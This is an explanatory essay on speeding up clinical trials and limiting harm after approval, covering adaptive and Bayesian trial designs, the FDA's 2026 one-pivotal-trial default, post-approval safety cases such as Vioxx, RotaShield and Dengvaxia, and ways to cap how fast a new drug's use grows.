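RECOVERY was fast without lowering the standard of proof. Its researchers planned for about 2,000 patients on each drug and 4,000 on usual care, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a one-fifth cut in deaths even with a 1% significance threshold instead of the usual 5%. They saved time by keeping the forms short, letting ordinary hospital staff enroll patients and using national health records to find out who had died. The trial also went faster because hospitals were full of patients and the outcome was measured after only 28 days.

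REMAP-CAP, an international trial in intensive care, had been enrolling patients with severe pneumonia since 2016, and its researchers had planned for a pandemic. Its Bayesian design let them assign more patients to treatments that were doing well. When RECOVERY's result arrived in June 2020, they stopped assigning patients to a group without steroids. Their own data from 384 patients gave a 93% probability that a fixed course of hydrocortisone, a similar drug, helped, below the 99% they required.

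REMAP-CAP's researchers later found that tocilizumab, an arthritis drug, passed that threshold. In hospital, 28% of the patients who took it died, compared with 36% of those who received neither it nor a similar drug. RECOVERY's researchers, who were already testing tocilizumab in a trial of 4,116 patients, confirmed that it works but found about half the benefit, with death rates of 31% among patients assigned the drug and 35% among the others. REMAP-CAP's patients were sicker on average, which may explain some of the difference, and early stopping may explain some of the rest.

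I-SPY 2, a fast Phase 2 trial that began in 2010, tests drugs for high-risk breast cancer before surgery and checks whether any cancer is left at surgery about six months later. A drug "graduates" when the researchers' model gives it at least an 85% chance of succeeding in a Phase 3 trial of 300 patients. The trial tests each drug on no more than about 120 patients.

Pembrolizumab graduated from I-SPY 2, and a Phase 3 trial later showed that it helps patients with one aggressive type, triple-negative cancer, live longer. A combination of veliparib and carboplatin also graduated, after 72 patients had taken it. Among those with triple-negative cancer, the estimated share with no cancer left was 51%, compared with 26% in the control group. A Phase 3 trial of 634 patients then tested how much each drug contributed. The share with no cancer left was 53% with both drugs, 58% with carboplatin alone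 and 31% with neither, so the improvement came from carboplatin. I-SPY 2 had correctly predicted that the combination would be better than standard treatment, but an approval based on that prediction would have led patients to take veliparib without benefit.

### The part of a trial that nobody can speed up

Covid-19 vaccine developers saved time by overlapping trial phases. Moderna gave its first volunteer a dose on 16 March 2020, began Phase 2 in late May and began Phase 3 on 27 July, while still following the Phase 1 volunteers. Pfizer and BioNTech combined all the phases in one trial. Companies also made doses before they knew whether their vaccines worked. If a vaccine had failed, they and the governments paying them would have lost money, but no patient would have been worse off.

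The Phase 3 trials of Covid-19 vaccines were large. Pfizer's had about 43,500 people, and in the main analysis 8 people who had received the vaccine caught Covid-19, compared with 162 on placebo. The trial finished quickly because the virus was widespread. If infections had been a tenth as common, Pfizer would have needed about ten times as many people, or ten times as long, to count the same number of cases.

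The FDA also wanted two months of safety data after the last dose for at least half of the participants. Pfizer announced on 9 November that the vaccine was more than 90% effective, but did not apply for authorisation until 20 November, when it had that data. Rarer side effects appeared only after millions of people had been vaccinated.

Companies can recruit faster by adding hospitals, and they can cut paperwork, as the FDA is trying to do with its real-time trials. Neither change shortens the time each patient has to be followed. Each patient in rentosertib's Phase 3 trial takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and the main results should come about three years after the first dose. If Insilico could enroll all 320 patients on the first day, it would save about two years, but the results would still take about a year.

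Fast recruitment can even make an adaptive design pointless. If those 320 patients all joined within six months, everyone would be enrolled before the first 52-week results came in, so an early look at those results could no longer reduce the number of people in the trial.

### Where the rules stand

The regulators' guideline on adaptive designs, E20, is not yet in force. They agreed on a draft in June 2025, and FDA published it that September, labelled "Not for implementation". Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator, reports in *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* that the guideline adopted in final form in June 2026 was on a different subject, and that the next meeting is on 17 and 18 November.

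Companies mostly like the draft but object that they would have to justify an adaptive design more thoroughly than an ordinary one (Eglovitch 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). Their objection is reasonable for the simplest designs. According to the draft, a carefully planned early look at the data may add very little uncertainty, so a company that uses standard stopping boundaries should not need a long justification. A company that uses response-adaptive randomisation or heavy borrowing should have to provide one.

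The FDA published its Bayesian guidance in January 2026, also as a draft, with comments due by 13 March (Federal Register, 2026). The guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (FDA, 2026), covers both early and pivotal trials, and includes borrowing information from past trials or between groups of patients in the same trial. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, stresses that a company may use these methods only if it says in advance what counts as success, defends its prior, works out how often the design would give wrong answers and lets reviewers check its computations.

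The FDA has also revised its draft guidance on master protocols, the shared plans behind trials such as RECOVERY, according to RAPS's *FDA revises master protocol guidance with new section on basket trials*. The new section covers basket trials, which test one drug in several diseases at once.

### From two pivotal trials to one

All of these designs are meant to keep a single trial's error rate unchanged. In February 2026, the FDA changed the number of trials it normally requires. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced that the agency would normally approve a new drug based on one adequate, well-controlled trial plus "confirmatory evidence". Vinay Prasad ran the agency's centre for biologics at the time.

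The new default of one trial changed FDA policy but not the law. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* explains that the FDA has been allowed to accept one trial with supporting evidence since 1997, and it has often done so. BioPharma Dive notes that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 reached the market with one pivotal trial. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 approvals were most often based on one study. Most of these drugs were for cancer or rare diseases, so AJMC expects the new default to matter more for common diseases.

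Makary has since left the agency, and Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA Announces a Single Pivotal Trial as the New Default Standard* (2026) described Prasad as "outgoing" in April. The policy has outlasted them. HHS included draft guidance on it in Operation TrialBlazer in June, and Clinical Supply Leader's December column *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* treats it as the FDA's current standard.

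### What the second trial does

Suppose 1,000 candidates reach pivotal testing and 100 of them work. Each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a drug that works, which statisticians call its power, and a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that doesn't. If the FDA requires one trial, it approves

100 × 0.80 = 80 good drugs and 900 × 0.025 = 22.5 useless ones.

If it requires two, it approves

100 × 0.80² = 64 good drugs and 900 × 0.025² = 0.6 useless ones.

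AI could change both the number of candidates and the share that work:

| Candidates | Number that work | One trial: good | One trial: useless | Useless share of approvals | Two trials: good | Two trials: useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 22.5 | 22% | 64 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 240 | 17.5 | 7% | 192 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 225 | 22% | 640 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 2,400 | 175 | 7% | 1,920 | 4.4 |
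| 10,000 | 300 | 240 | 242.5 | 50% | 192 | 6.1 |

If AI triples the share of candidates that work, a newly approved drug is much less likely to be useless. If AI only produces ten times as many candidates, that risk stays the same, but there are ten times as many useless drugs for doctors to learn about, insurers to pay for and regulators to monitor. If AI does both, the share of approved drugs that are useless falls from 22% to 7%, while their number rises from about 22 to 175.

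The last row shows the worst case, in which AI makes candidates so cheap that companies test ten times as many, but still no more than 300 work. Half of the drugs approved after one trial would be useless, compared with about 3% of those approved after two.

Today's candidates work more often than in any of these rows. If only 10% worked, about 10% of pivotal trials would succeed, but Sertkaya and Berger found that 65.5% of candidates get through Phase 3. If 600 of 1,000 candidates worked, one trial would approve 480 good drugs and 10 useless ones, a useless share of about 2%. Candidates in pivotal trials work this often mainly because Phase 2 removes most of the failures first. A regulator that requires only one pivotal trial therefore relies more on Phase 2, and should be slower to let companies skip it.

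The FDA can also use the pass rate of pivotal trials to watch for a rise in false approvals, since it can't directly observe how many candidates work. If the pass rate fell from more than half to a quarter as AI-designed candidates arrived, the share of one-trial approvals that went to ineffective candidates would probably have risen to about 7%, and the agency would have good reason to ask for two trials again.

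### The defence of one trial

Prasad and Makary accept that a second trial screens out nearly all the useless drugs that pass the first. But they say this would matter most if companies tested inert substances at random, and that researchers now know far more about how a drug works before they test it. The confirmatory evidence could be knowledge of the drug's mechanism, results in a related disease, animal studies, results from similar drugs or data from ordinary care.

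How much confirmatory evidence helps depends on whether it is new. To replace the second trial, it would have to screen out 97.5% of the useless drugs that passed the first. A plausible mechanism can't do that, because nearly every drug that reaches Phase 3 has one, including those that fail. Results from similar drugs are much better evidence. Zasocitinib had such support from the trials of deucravacitinib, but rentosertib has no such predecessor. The FDA should also not count a prediction as confirmation if it comes from the AI model the company used to choose the drug.

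The second argument is cost. Prasad and Makary put the price of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million, and such trials can take years. In the first row of the table, 102 drugs pass their first trial. Giving each of them a second trial would cost between $3 billion and $15 billion in total. This would stop 22 useless drugs, at $140 million to $700 million each, but would also wrongly reject 16 good ones. That could be a fair price for a pill that millions of people will take for decades, but it is hard to justify for a disease with a few thousand patients.

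A stricter threshold would remove most of the conflict. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* quotes Makary as saying that one trial can have the same statistical power as two. A company could combine the patients from two trials into one, and the FDA could approve the drug only if a useless drug would do that well at most once in 1,600 trials. By the same arithmetic, about 77 of the 100 good drugs would pass this single trial, compared with 64 for two separate trials, and no more useless drugs would pass. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, saying that many of the large heart trials he worked on essentially met the two-trial standard in this way. Prasad and Makary promise to look carefully at the size of the effect and the statistical plan, but they do not commit the FDA to a stricter threshold, so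 a company can run one trial of the ordinary size and pass at the ordinary threshold.

### What the critics reply

Making a single trial very large doesn't protect against faults such as unusual patients or a placebo group that does badly for an unrelated reason. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, after one promising trial, but a larger second trial found no benefit. Prasad and Makary respond that two badly designed trials can both be wrong, and that reviewers will examine one trial more closely than they could examine two. Their argument holds for faults that reviewers can see in the plan, such as a comparison with an outdated treatment, but it is less convincing for faults that emerge only when a second group of researchers gets a different answer.

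One trial also reveals less about safety than two. An average Phase 3 trial has 630 people. If half of them take the drug, a side effect that affects one person in 1,000 has about a 27% chance of appearing at least once, compared with about 47% in two such trials. Prasad and Makary plan to collect more data after approval, but Califf noted that their article gave no details of how.

Others object mainly to how the FDA made the decision. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked Al-Faruque whether anyone had been consulted and what data supported a two-page opinion piece. Richard Pazdur, who led the agency's cancer centre for many years, told The Wall Street Journal that the policy and how it became public were among the reasons he left. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter on drug safety, calls for the same rigorous standard for every product and accuses the agency of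 deciding by "political, personal and scientific whims".

The complaint about predictability has merit. The FDA may still ask for two trials if a drug's mechanism is vague or nonspecific, the outcome is short-term or a surrogate, or the trial has some weakness. Those exceptions are sensible, but they could cover a large share of drugs, and a company needs to know years in advance whether they cover its own. An industry expert told Al-Faruque that the announcement did not make this clearer. BioCentury's *FDA’s prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) doubts that the policy will produce the "surge" in drug development that Makary predicted, since the FDA was already accepting single trials.

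The FDA could settle much of this by publishing a rule that one trial at the one-in-1,600 level is enough for a drug if earlier drugs have already shown that its target is a good one. Zasocitinib would have qualified, because its effect was so large that either of its two pivotal trials would have passed by a wide margin. A drug with a new target would need two trials run by separate teams, unless the disease was too rare or too quickly fatal to allow two. The rule would save a trial for companies that use AI to improve on known drugs, but not for those that use it to find new targets.

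## Harms found after approval and how fast use should widen

Even two pivotal trials usually include too few people to reveal a rare harm. After approval, doctors may prescribe the drug to millions of patients before anyone notices a problem. The number of people hurt depends partly on how fast use grows in the meantime. Governments and health systems can sometimes control that growth.

### What trials cannot rule out

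Suppose *n* people take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm. The drug may still cause it. To find the highest rate that fits the result, researchers look for the rate *π* at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no cases. As *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains, this means solving

(1 − *π*)ⁿ = 0.05.

If none of the *n* people who take a drug has a particular harm, the true rate of that harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 people, that limit is 1 in 1,000. Even if all 1,801 people in zasocitinib's two pivotal trials had taken the drug, the trials could not have ruled out an unseen harm that affects 1 in 600. In the Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, the lung drug, about 160 people will take the drug if half the patients get a placebo, so the limit will be about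 1 in 50.

The rule assumes that researchers would have noticed a case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no serious harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule can also make a drug look worse than it is. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators want companies to use the rule to estimate how common a harm is when it is first reported after approval. If a company had tested its drug on 300 people and one case was then reported among a million users, the rule would allow for a rate as high as 1 in 100, though the real rate is probably far lower.

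A harm is much harder to find if it looks like an illness that many people get anyway. Suppose a drug gives one user in 200 a heart attack each year. If nobody else ever had heart attacks, researchers who followed 600 users for a year would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and that case would strongly suggest the drug was the cause. But if 1% of similar people who don't take the drug have a heart attack each year, the drug raises the rate from 1% to 1.5%. Researchers would then need to follow about 21,000 people for a year, half of them on a placebo, to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

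### Five rollouts compared

All five products in this table reached large numbers of people before officials or the manufacturer acted on a harm. The last column gives rough estimates.

| | Harm | Time from launch to action | People who had received it | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx, a painkiller | Heart attacks and strokes | 5 years 4 months | Over 80 million | 88,000 to 140,000 in the US alone |
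| US swine flu vaccine, 1976 | Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis | 10 weeks | 45 million | 450 |
| RotaShield, an infant vaccine | Bowel obstruction | 10 months | 1 million | 100 |
| Dengvaxia in the Philippines | Severe dengue | About 20 months | 830,000 | Perhaps 500 to 1,700 |
| Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine in the US | Blood clots with low platelets | 6 weeks | 7 to 8 million | 39 |

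### Why Vioxx stayed on sale for five years

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999 as an arthritis treatment less likely than older drugs to cause stomach ulcers. *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D* (Kweder, 2004) gave the US Senate the FDA's account. About 5,000 people had taken Vioxx before approval, with no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes. Merck then compared it with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients on Vioxx had about five times as many heart attacks. But the trial had no placebo group, because untreated patients would have been in too much pain, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them.

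The FDA added the results to the label in April 2002 and waited for placebo-controlled trials in which Merck was testing the drug for new uses. In September 2004, one of these trials showed more heart attacks and strokes in patients taking Vioxx than in those taking a placebo, starting after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug within days.

Evidence that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack may have been available years earlier. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* pooled the randomised trials of Vioxx (rofecoxib). By the end of 2000, they had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk on Vioxx was 2.3 times as high as in the comparison groups. It made little difference whether those groups took naproxen, another painkiller or a placebo, so a protective effect of naproxen probably didn't explain the result. A separate analysis of the placebo-controlled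 trials found an increased risk by June 2001. MDedge reported that Merck called that analysis flawed, and that all its authors were or had been consultants for people suing the company. This conflict of interest is a reason for caution, but the two analyses broadly agree. Merck or the FDA could have pooled the results as each trial finished.

Doctors were unlikely to report the problem, since few would suspect a painkiller when a 74-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, cite an estimate that doctors and patients fail to report more than 90% of serious drug reactions. They tested whether British medical records could have revealed the danger of Vioxx sooner. For about 3,200 Vioxx users who had had a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure,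 they compared each patient's use of the drug in the three months before the event with the same patient's use in earlier three-month periods. Patients had been taking it in 42% of the periods just before the event and 29% of the earlier ones. This method would have shown a clear signal with two years of records, while a more conventional comparison with other Vioxx users of the same age and sex would have needed three.

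Both dates are probably optimistic, because the researchers already knew which harm to look for. The faster method has another weakness. Use of a new drug grows over time, so patients may be more likely to have taken it recently than a year earlier, even if it is harmless. But a warning after three years would have come more than two years before the withdrawal.

The estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease assumes that Vioxx raised the risk as much in ordinary patients as it did in two of Merck's trials. The conventional British comparison found that it raised the risk by only 18%. The same calculation with that figure gives roughly 10,000 to 16,000 cases, still far more than for any other product in the table.

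### Why rare illnesses are easier to catch

US officials responded within weeks to extremely rare clots that followed the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 27 February 2021. On 13 April, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, recommended a pause after six people developed clots in the veins that drain the brain. They also had low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot.

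MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021) described the first 15 confirmed cases of blood clots with low platelets after Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*. All were women, and their symptoms began 6 to 15 days after the injection. Low platelets normally cause bleeding, so the combination was strange enough for doctors to notice and report. European doctors had also just described the same syndrome after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology.

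Even so, the reports lagged well behind the illness. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* later reported 39 cases among people vaccinated before the pause, more than six times the number that had triggered it.

In 1976 the US government set up a surveillance system before it began vaccinating people against swine flu. A flu virus similar to that of the 1918 pandemic had infected more than 200 army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and health officials wanted to immunise the whole country. The programme vaccinated 45 million people in 10 weeks, according to Sencer and Millar's *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). Surveillance detected more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, and officials stopped vaccinating on 16 December. According to *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011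 influenza vaccination*, the vaccine caused about ten extra cases per million people vaccinated, or about 450 in all. At the average rate of 4.5 million vaccinations a week, each further week would have added about 45 cases.

The pandemic never came, so the vaccine had no benefit to offset those cases. One government adviser had wanted to make the vaccine but stockpile it. Sencer, then the CDC's director, and Millar recall that officials feared the virus would spread faster than they could vaccinate. The fear was reasonable, because at 4.5 million injections a week it would have taken nearly six months to reach half the population. But officials could have started with the people most at risk and held back the rest until the virus appeared somewhere else.

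RotaShield, a vaccine that protected infants against severe diarrhoea caused by rotavirus, was harder to judge. In trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another, compared with 1 of 4,633 infants in the control group. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the vaccine's label mentioned intussusception and officials decided to watch for cases.

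CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* describes the evidence available in July 1999, ten months after the vaccine's approval. The national reporting system had received 15 reports of the blockage. By chance alone, 14 to 16 infants would have developed it within a week of a dose, so the reports didn't show an excess. But the CDC knew that many cases go unreported, and 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of vaccination. Records from a California health plan and from Minnesota also suggested a higher rate, though neither had enough cases to confirm it.

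The CDC sensibly advised doctors to postpone the vaccine anyway. In most of the country the rotavirus season was four to six months away, so American infants would lose little by waiting, and the agency expected better data within months. Those data confirmed the risk, although the first estimate of 1 in 2,500 later fell to 1 in 10,000, according to MIT Technology Review's *Rewriting Life*. By the time the manufacturer, Wyeth, withdrew RotaShield in October 1999, doctors had confirmed 101 cases, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*.

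### What stopping can cost

Rotavirus killed about 20 American children a year, but about 500,000 a year in Africa and Asia, or roughly one in 220 of the 110 million or so born there annually. Bhan and Green (2011), in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, describe how the American withdrawal set back efforts to protect those children. If RotaShield had prevented only half of these deaths, vaccinating 10,000 infants would have saved more than 20 lives and caused about one bowel obstruction. Surgeons can usually treat an obstruction, though many families in poor countries live far from a surgeon. American officials made the right decision for American infants, but other countries needed to weigh the vaccine's risks and benefits for their own. Replacement vaccines arrived in 2006, seven years after the withdrawal, according to *The Rotavirus Vaccine Landscape, an Update*.

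The Johnson & Johnson pause lasted ten days. MacNeil and colleagues report a forecast that resuming vaccination at half the earlier rate would prevent 586 to 1,435 deaths from Covid-19 over six months and lead to 26 cases of the clotting syndrome. The government's vaccine advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination, with a warning about clots.

For women under 50, the balance was much closer. A million doses would prevent six Covid-19 deaths in a month and cause about seven cases of clotting. Since three of the first 15 patients died, seven cases would mean one or two deaths. These women were still slightly safer with the vaccine than unvaccinated, but they could choose an mRNA vaccine, which had caused no such clots. In December 2021 the advisers recommended the mRNA vaccines over Johnson & Johnson's for all adults.

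The pause also damaged trust. The share of Americans willing to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell from 49% to 19%. But the pause gave officials time to warn doctors not to treat these clots with heparin, a common treatment for other clots.

### Dengvaxia: a harm that took three years to appear

Dengue is a viral disease spread by mosquitoes, and a second infection is often worse than the first. Sanofi's vaccine Dengvaxia partly protects people who have already had dengue. In people who haven't, it seems to act like a silent first infection, so their first real infection resembles a second one.

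Sanofi first won approval for its dengue vaccine in 2015, after two Phase 3 trials and one season of monitoring for disease, according to *Is new dengue vaccine efficacy data a relief or cause for concern?* In the third year of the trials, the youngest vaccinated children had more hospital admissions than unvaccinated ones. Sanofi recommended the vaccine only for people aged nine and over, which would have solved the problem if age had been the cause. The researchers could not easily check whether earlier infection was the cause instead, because they had taken blood samples from too few participants before vaccination.

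The Philippines began vaccinating schoolchildren against dengue in early 2016. In November 2017, Sanofi reported that the vaccine could harm people who had never had dengue, and the government suspended the programme. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* reports that more than 830,000 children were vaccinated, and estimates that 15 to 20% of children that age had never been infected.

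*Dengue Vaccine* reports that, among children in the trials who had never had dengue before, about 2% of those vaccinated were hospitalized with it over five years, compared with 1% of those given a placebo. The relative increase was 41%, but the trials included too few such children to rule out chance. Applying these rounded figures to the Philippines gives about 500 to 1,700 extra hospital admissions. The true number could be lower, partly because half of the children there had received only one of the three doses.

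Parents could not tell which dengue cases Dengvaxia had caused. *Identification of prior dengue-naïve Dengvaxia recipients* cites an estimate of 5,158 dengue hospitalisations among vaccinated children over four years, most of which would probably have happened anyway. The public and the media widely blamed the vaccine for all of them, and many Filipinos lost confidence in other vaccines. If the government had begun with a few tens of thousands of children, tested their blood first and followed them for three seasons, it would probably have found the danger while putting far fewer children at risk. But the other children would have waited three years for a vaccine that would have helped most of them.

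### How fast to let use grow

Suppose a new drug harms one person in 10,000, and the harm appears six months after treatment. By the rule of three, about 30,000 people must take the drug for a 95% chance of at least one case. That case appears six months later. If the number of people ever treated doubles every month, it will by then have reached

30,000 × 2⁶ = 1.92 million,

and about 190 of them will suffer the harm. If the number doubles every six months, it will have reached 60,000, and about six will suffer the harm.

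In general, if a harm takes a time *L* to appear and use doubles in a time *D*, the number of people harmed is about

3 × 2^(*L*/*D*).

The harm's frequency drops out of the formula. A more common harm shows up in a smaller group, so the number of victims is the same. What matters is how latency, the time between treatment and harm, compares with the doubling time:

| Latency | Use doubles every month | Use doubles every 6 months | Use doubles every year |
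|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 months | 190 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 year | 12,000 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 years | Limited only by the number of patients | 190 | 24 |

Use should therefore not double in much less time than the harms that worry researchers most take to appear. The figures also assume that a doctor recognises and reports the first case. If doctors report only one case in ten, every figure in the table becomes about ten times as large.

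A harm is even harder to detect when people also develop the same illness without the treatment. If one person in 1,000 would develop it within six months anyway, researchers would have to compare about 2.2 million treated people with as many similar untreated people to have a 90% chance of finding an extra risk of one in 10,000. No practical release schedule could reveal that harm early. It is much easier to detect that a drug has doubled a common risk. If a drug raised the yearly rate of heart attacks from 1% to 2%, a one-year randomised trial of about 6,200 people would probably detect the increase. For a drug that millions of older people will take every day, the company should start such a trial in the first months of sales.

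A single pause works better than slow, steady growth. Suppose 1,000 people take the drug at launch. If the number of users doubles every six months, it takes almost three years to reach 60,000. If it doubles every month up to 30,000 and then stops for six months, this takes about 11 months, and only about three people suffer the harm. If no harm has been found by then, use can grow as fast as doctors and patients want.

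Patients still lose the benefit while they wait. A six-month pause for the lifesaving drug in the earlier example would lead to about 1,000 more deaths, and would spare about five people a harm that affects one in 10,000. A pause makes more sense for a drug like a psoriasis pill with a new target, because many people might take it for years and they have other treatments in the meantime.

### Who could enforce a cap

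Once the FDA has approved a drug, American doctors can generally prescribe it to anyone they think it will help, even for diseases the agency has not considered. Limiting how many patients receive it therefore requires someone who can refuse to supply the drug or to pay for it.

The FDA's strongest tool is a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a set of safety conditions it can attach to a drug under a 2007 law. In the strictest version, only certified doctors and pharmacies can supply the drug, and only to patients on a central list. Thalidomide returned to the market under similar restrictions in 1998 to treat a complication of leprosy, and women who could conceive had to take pregnancy tests.

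Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, shows how restricted distribution can produce evidence as well as prevent harm. The FDA approved it in November 2004. Its makers suspended sales three months later because a few patients had developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. The drug came back in 2006 under a programme that enrols every American patient who receives it. Doctors have since learned that the infection mostly affects people who carry a particular virus and have taken the drug for more than two years. They can now test for the virus and switch high-risk patients to another drug.

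Other programmes have a weaker record. In 2013 government inspectors reviewed 49 of them and reported that the FDA had found only seven were meeting all their goals. In 2025 the FDA ended the programme that required regular blood tests for people taking clozapine, a schizophrenia drug, partly because the requirements made the drug harder for patients to get.

A REMS could enforce a cap in practice, because a pharmacy has to check the list before supplying the drug, and the list could close at 30,000 names. The legal basis is doubtful, because the law ties such restrictions to a specific serious risk named on the drug's label. The FDA would therefore have trouble using them against a harm nobody has seen yet, and Congress would probably have to give it that power.

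Insurers and health services can also limit use. In the United States, Medicare sometimes pays for a treatment only if patients join a study. In the 1990s it did this for an operation that removes damaged lung tissue from people with emphysema. In the resulting trial, 16% of the sickest patients died within 30 days of surgery, compared with none of the similar patients who did not have the operation. In 2022 Medicare decided to pay for Alzheimer's antibodies with accelerated approval, such as Aduhelm, only in clinical trials. England's Cancer Drugs Fund pays for promising drugs for a limited period, within a fixed budget, while researchers collect more data.

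A payer could cap use by refusing claims above a certain number. This would work best in a country where one public system pays for nearly everyone. In the United States, private insurers might set different limits, and rich patients could pay for the drug themselves. A fair system would choose patients by medical need or by lottery.

Governments have the most control when they buy and distribute a product themselves. Vaccination sites across the United States stopped using the Johnson & Johnson vaccine almost at once, because the government supplied the doses. No one had comparable control over Vioxx, which reached patients through ordinary prescriptions. A manufacturer can also limit supply, but it has a strong financial reason not to.

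### Tools that cannot limit numbers

A registry records who received a treatment and what happened to them. It limits use only if patients must join before they can get the treatment, as with natalizumab. Voluntary registries often miss many patients, and those who do badly may stop responding, which makes a treatment look safer than it is. A registry also needs a comparison group if the suspected harm is common in people who haven't had the treatment.

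Sentinel is the FDA's system for searching insurance claims and medical records covering many millions of Americans. The data stay with the insurers and health systems, which run the FDA's queries and send back the results. Researchers using Sentinel linked RotaTeq, one of RotaShield's successors, to about 1.5 extra cases of bowel blockage per 100,000 first doses, a risk several times smaller than RotaShield's. After doctors reported an alarming number of bleeds in patients taking the blood thinner dabigatran, researchers used Sentinel to compare it with an older drug and found no excess bleeding. But they usually have to decide which harm to look for, and they lose track of many patients who change insurers, so the system is weaker for harms that take years to appear. The FDA can use Sentinel's results to decide when to stop a rollout, but it needs other tools to limit one.

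The European Union's conditional authorisation lets a company sell a drug for an unmet need before the evidence is complete. It lasts one year, and regulators can renew it while the company finishes its studies. The EU granted 30 of these authorisations from 2006 to 2016. By the end of that period, it had converted 11 to ordinary approvals and revoked none. Perhaps all 30 drugs were good, or perhaps regulators find it hard to withdraw a drug that patients are using. The yearly renewal limits how long a company can go without providing evidence, but not how many people take the drug in that year.

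From 2014 to 2016 the European Medicines Agency also tried an approach called adaptive pathways. A company would first seek approval for a small group of patients with the greatest need, then widen the approval as evidence arrived, some of it from ordinary care. Companies proposed 62 products, but only a few reached formal advice involving both regulators and the bodies that assess drugs for health systems. The agency found that companies had trouble planning how to collect useful evidence from ordinary care. Critics feared that weak early evidence would become the norm. The pilot created no new legal powers, so a narrow first approval would not have stopped doctors from prescribing the drug to other patients. Health systems also worried about paying for a drug they could not easily drop later.

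### The malaria vaccine pilot

The rollout of RTS,S, a malaria vaccine for young children, was limited by design and had a fair comparison group. *Safety profile of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine in infants and children* reports that the vaccine reduced malaria in its Phase 3 trial but seemed to have three dangers. Among the older children, the two vaccinated groups had 11 and 10 cases of meningitis, while the control group had one. Cerebral malaria, which affects the brain, was also more common with the vaccine. Among girls, 2.4% of those given the vaccine died, compared with 1.3% of those not given it.

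If the vaccine had no effect on meningitis, a split this uneven would happen by chance only about once in 600 trials. But researchers check hundreds of outcomes in such a large trial, and a few will look alarming by chance. No known mechanism explained why a malaria vaccine would cause meningitis.

Ghana, Kenya and Malawi began introducing the RTS,S malaria vaccine in stages in 2019. *Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* describes how researchers divided the pilot regions into 158 areas and randomly assigned each to receive the vaccine early or later. They tracked deaths throughout these areas and monitored 18 hospitals for meningitis and severe malaria. Because both groups of areas had the same background illnesses, comparing them could reveal an increase in a common cause of death that reports of individual cases would probably miss.

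*Assessing safety in the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine implementation programme* adds that the organisers agreed early how the results would guide the next decision, with safety and evidence of benefit coming first and problems with delivery left for later. In October 2021, after the pilot had found no sign of the three dangers, the World Health Organization recommended the vaccine for wider use. Without the pilot, countries might have rejected a good vaccine because of false alarms.

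India did something similar on a smaller scale with its own rotavirus vaccine, ROTAVAC. Trials before approval were too small to measure the risk of bowel blockage, so researchers monitored infants in three states during the public rollout. They found no increase in that risk, according to *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine*.

The malaria pilot's main fault was that it started late. The European Medicines Agency gave the vaccine a favourable opinion in July 2015, nearly four years before the first child in the pilot received a dose. The organisers spent those years raising money and planning, and nobody learned anything new about the vaccine's safety in ordinary use. A company or government that expects to need a staged rollout should plan and fund it while Phase 3 is still running.

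## Gene therapies and edits that cannot be undone

Patients can stop taking a pill that turns out to be dangerous, but halting a dangerous gene therapy usually protects only people who have not yet received it.

These therapies work in two main ways. In gene addition, a virus that researchers have stripped of its own genes carries a working gene into the patient's cells. In genome editing, an enzyme changes the patient's own DNA at a chosen place. A short strand of RNA, called the guide, leads the enzyme there by matching about 20 letters of the DNA.

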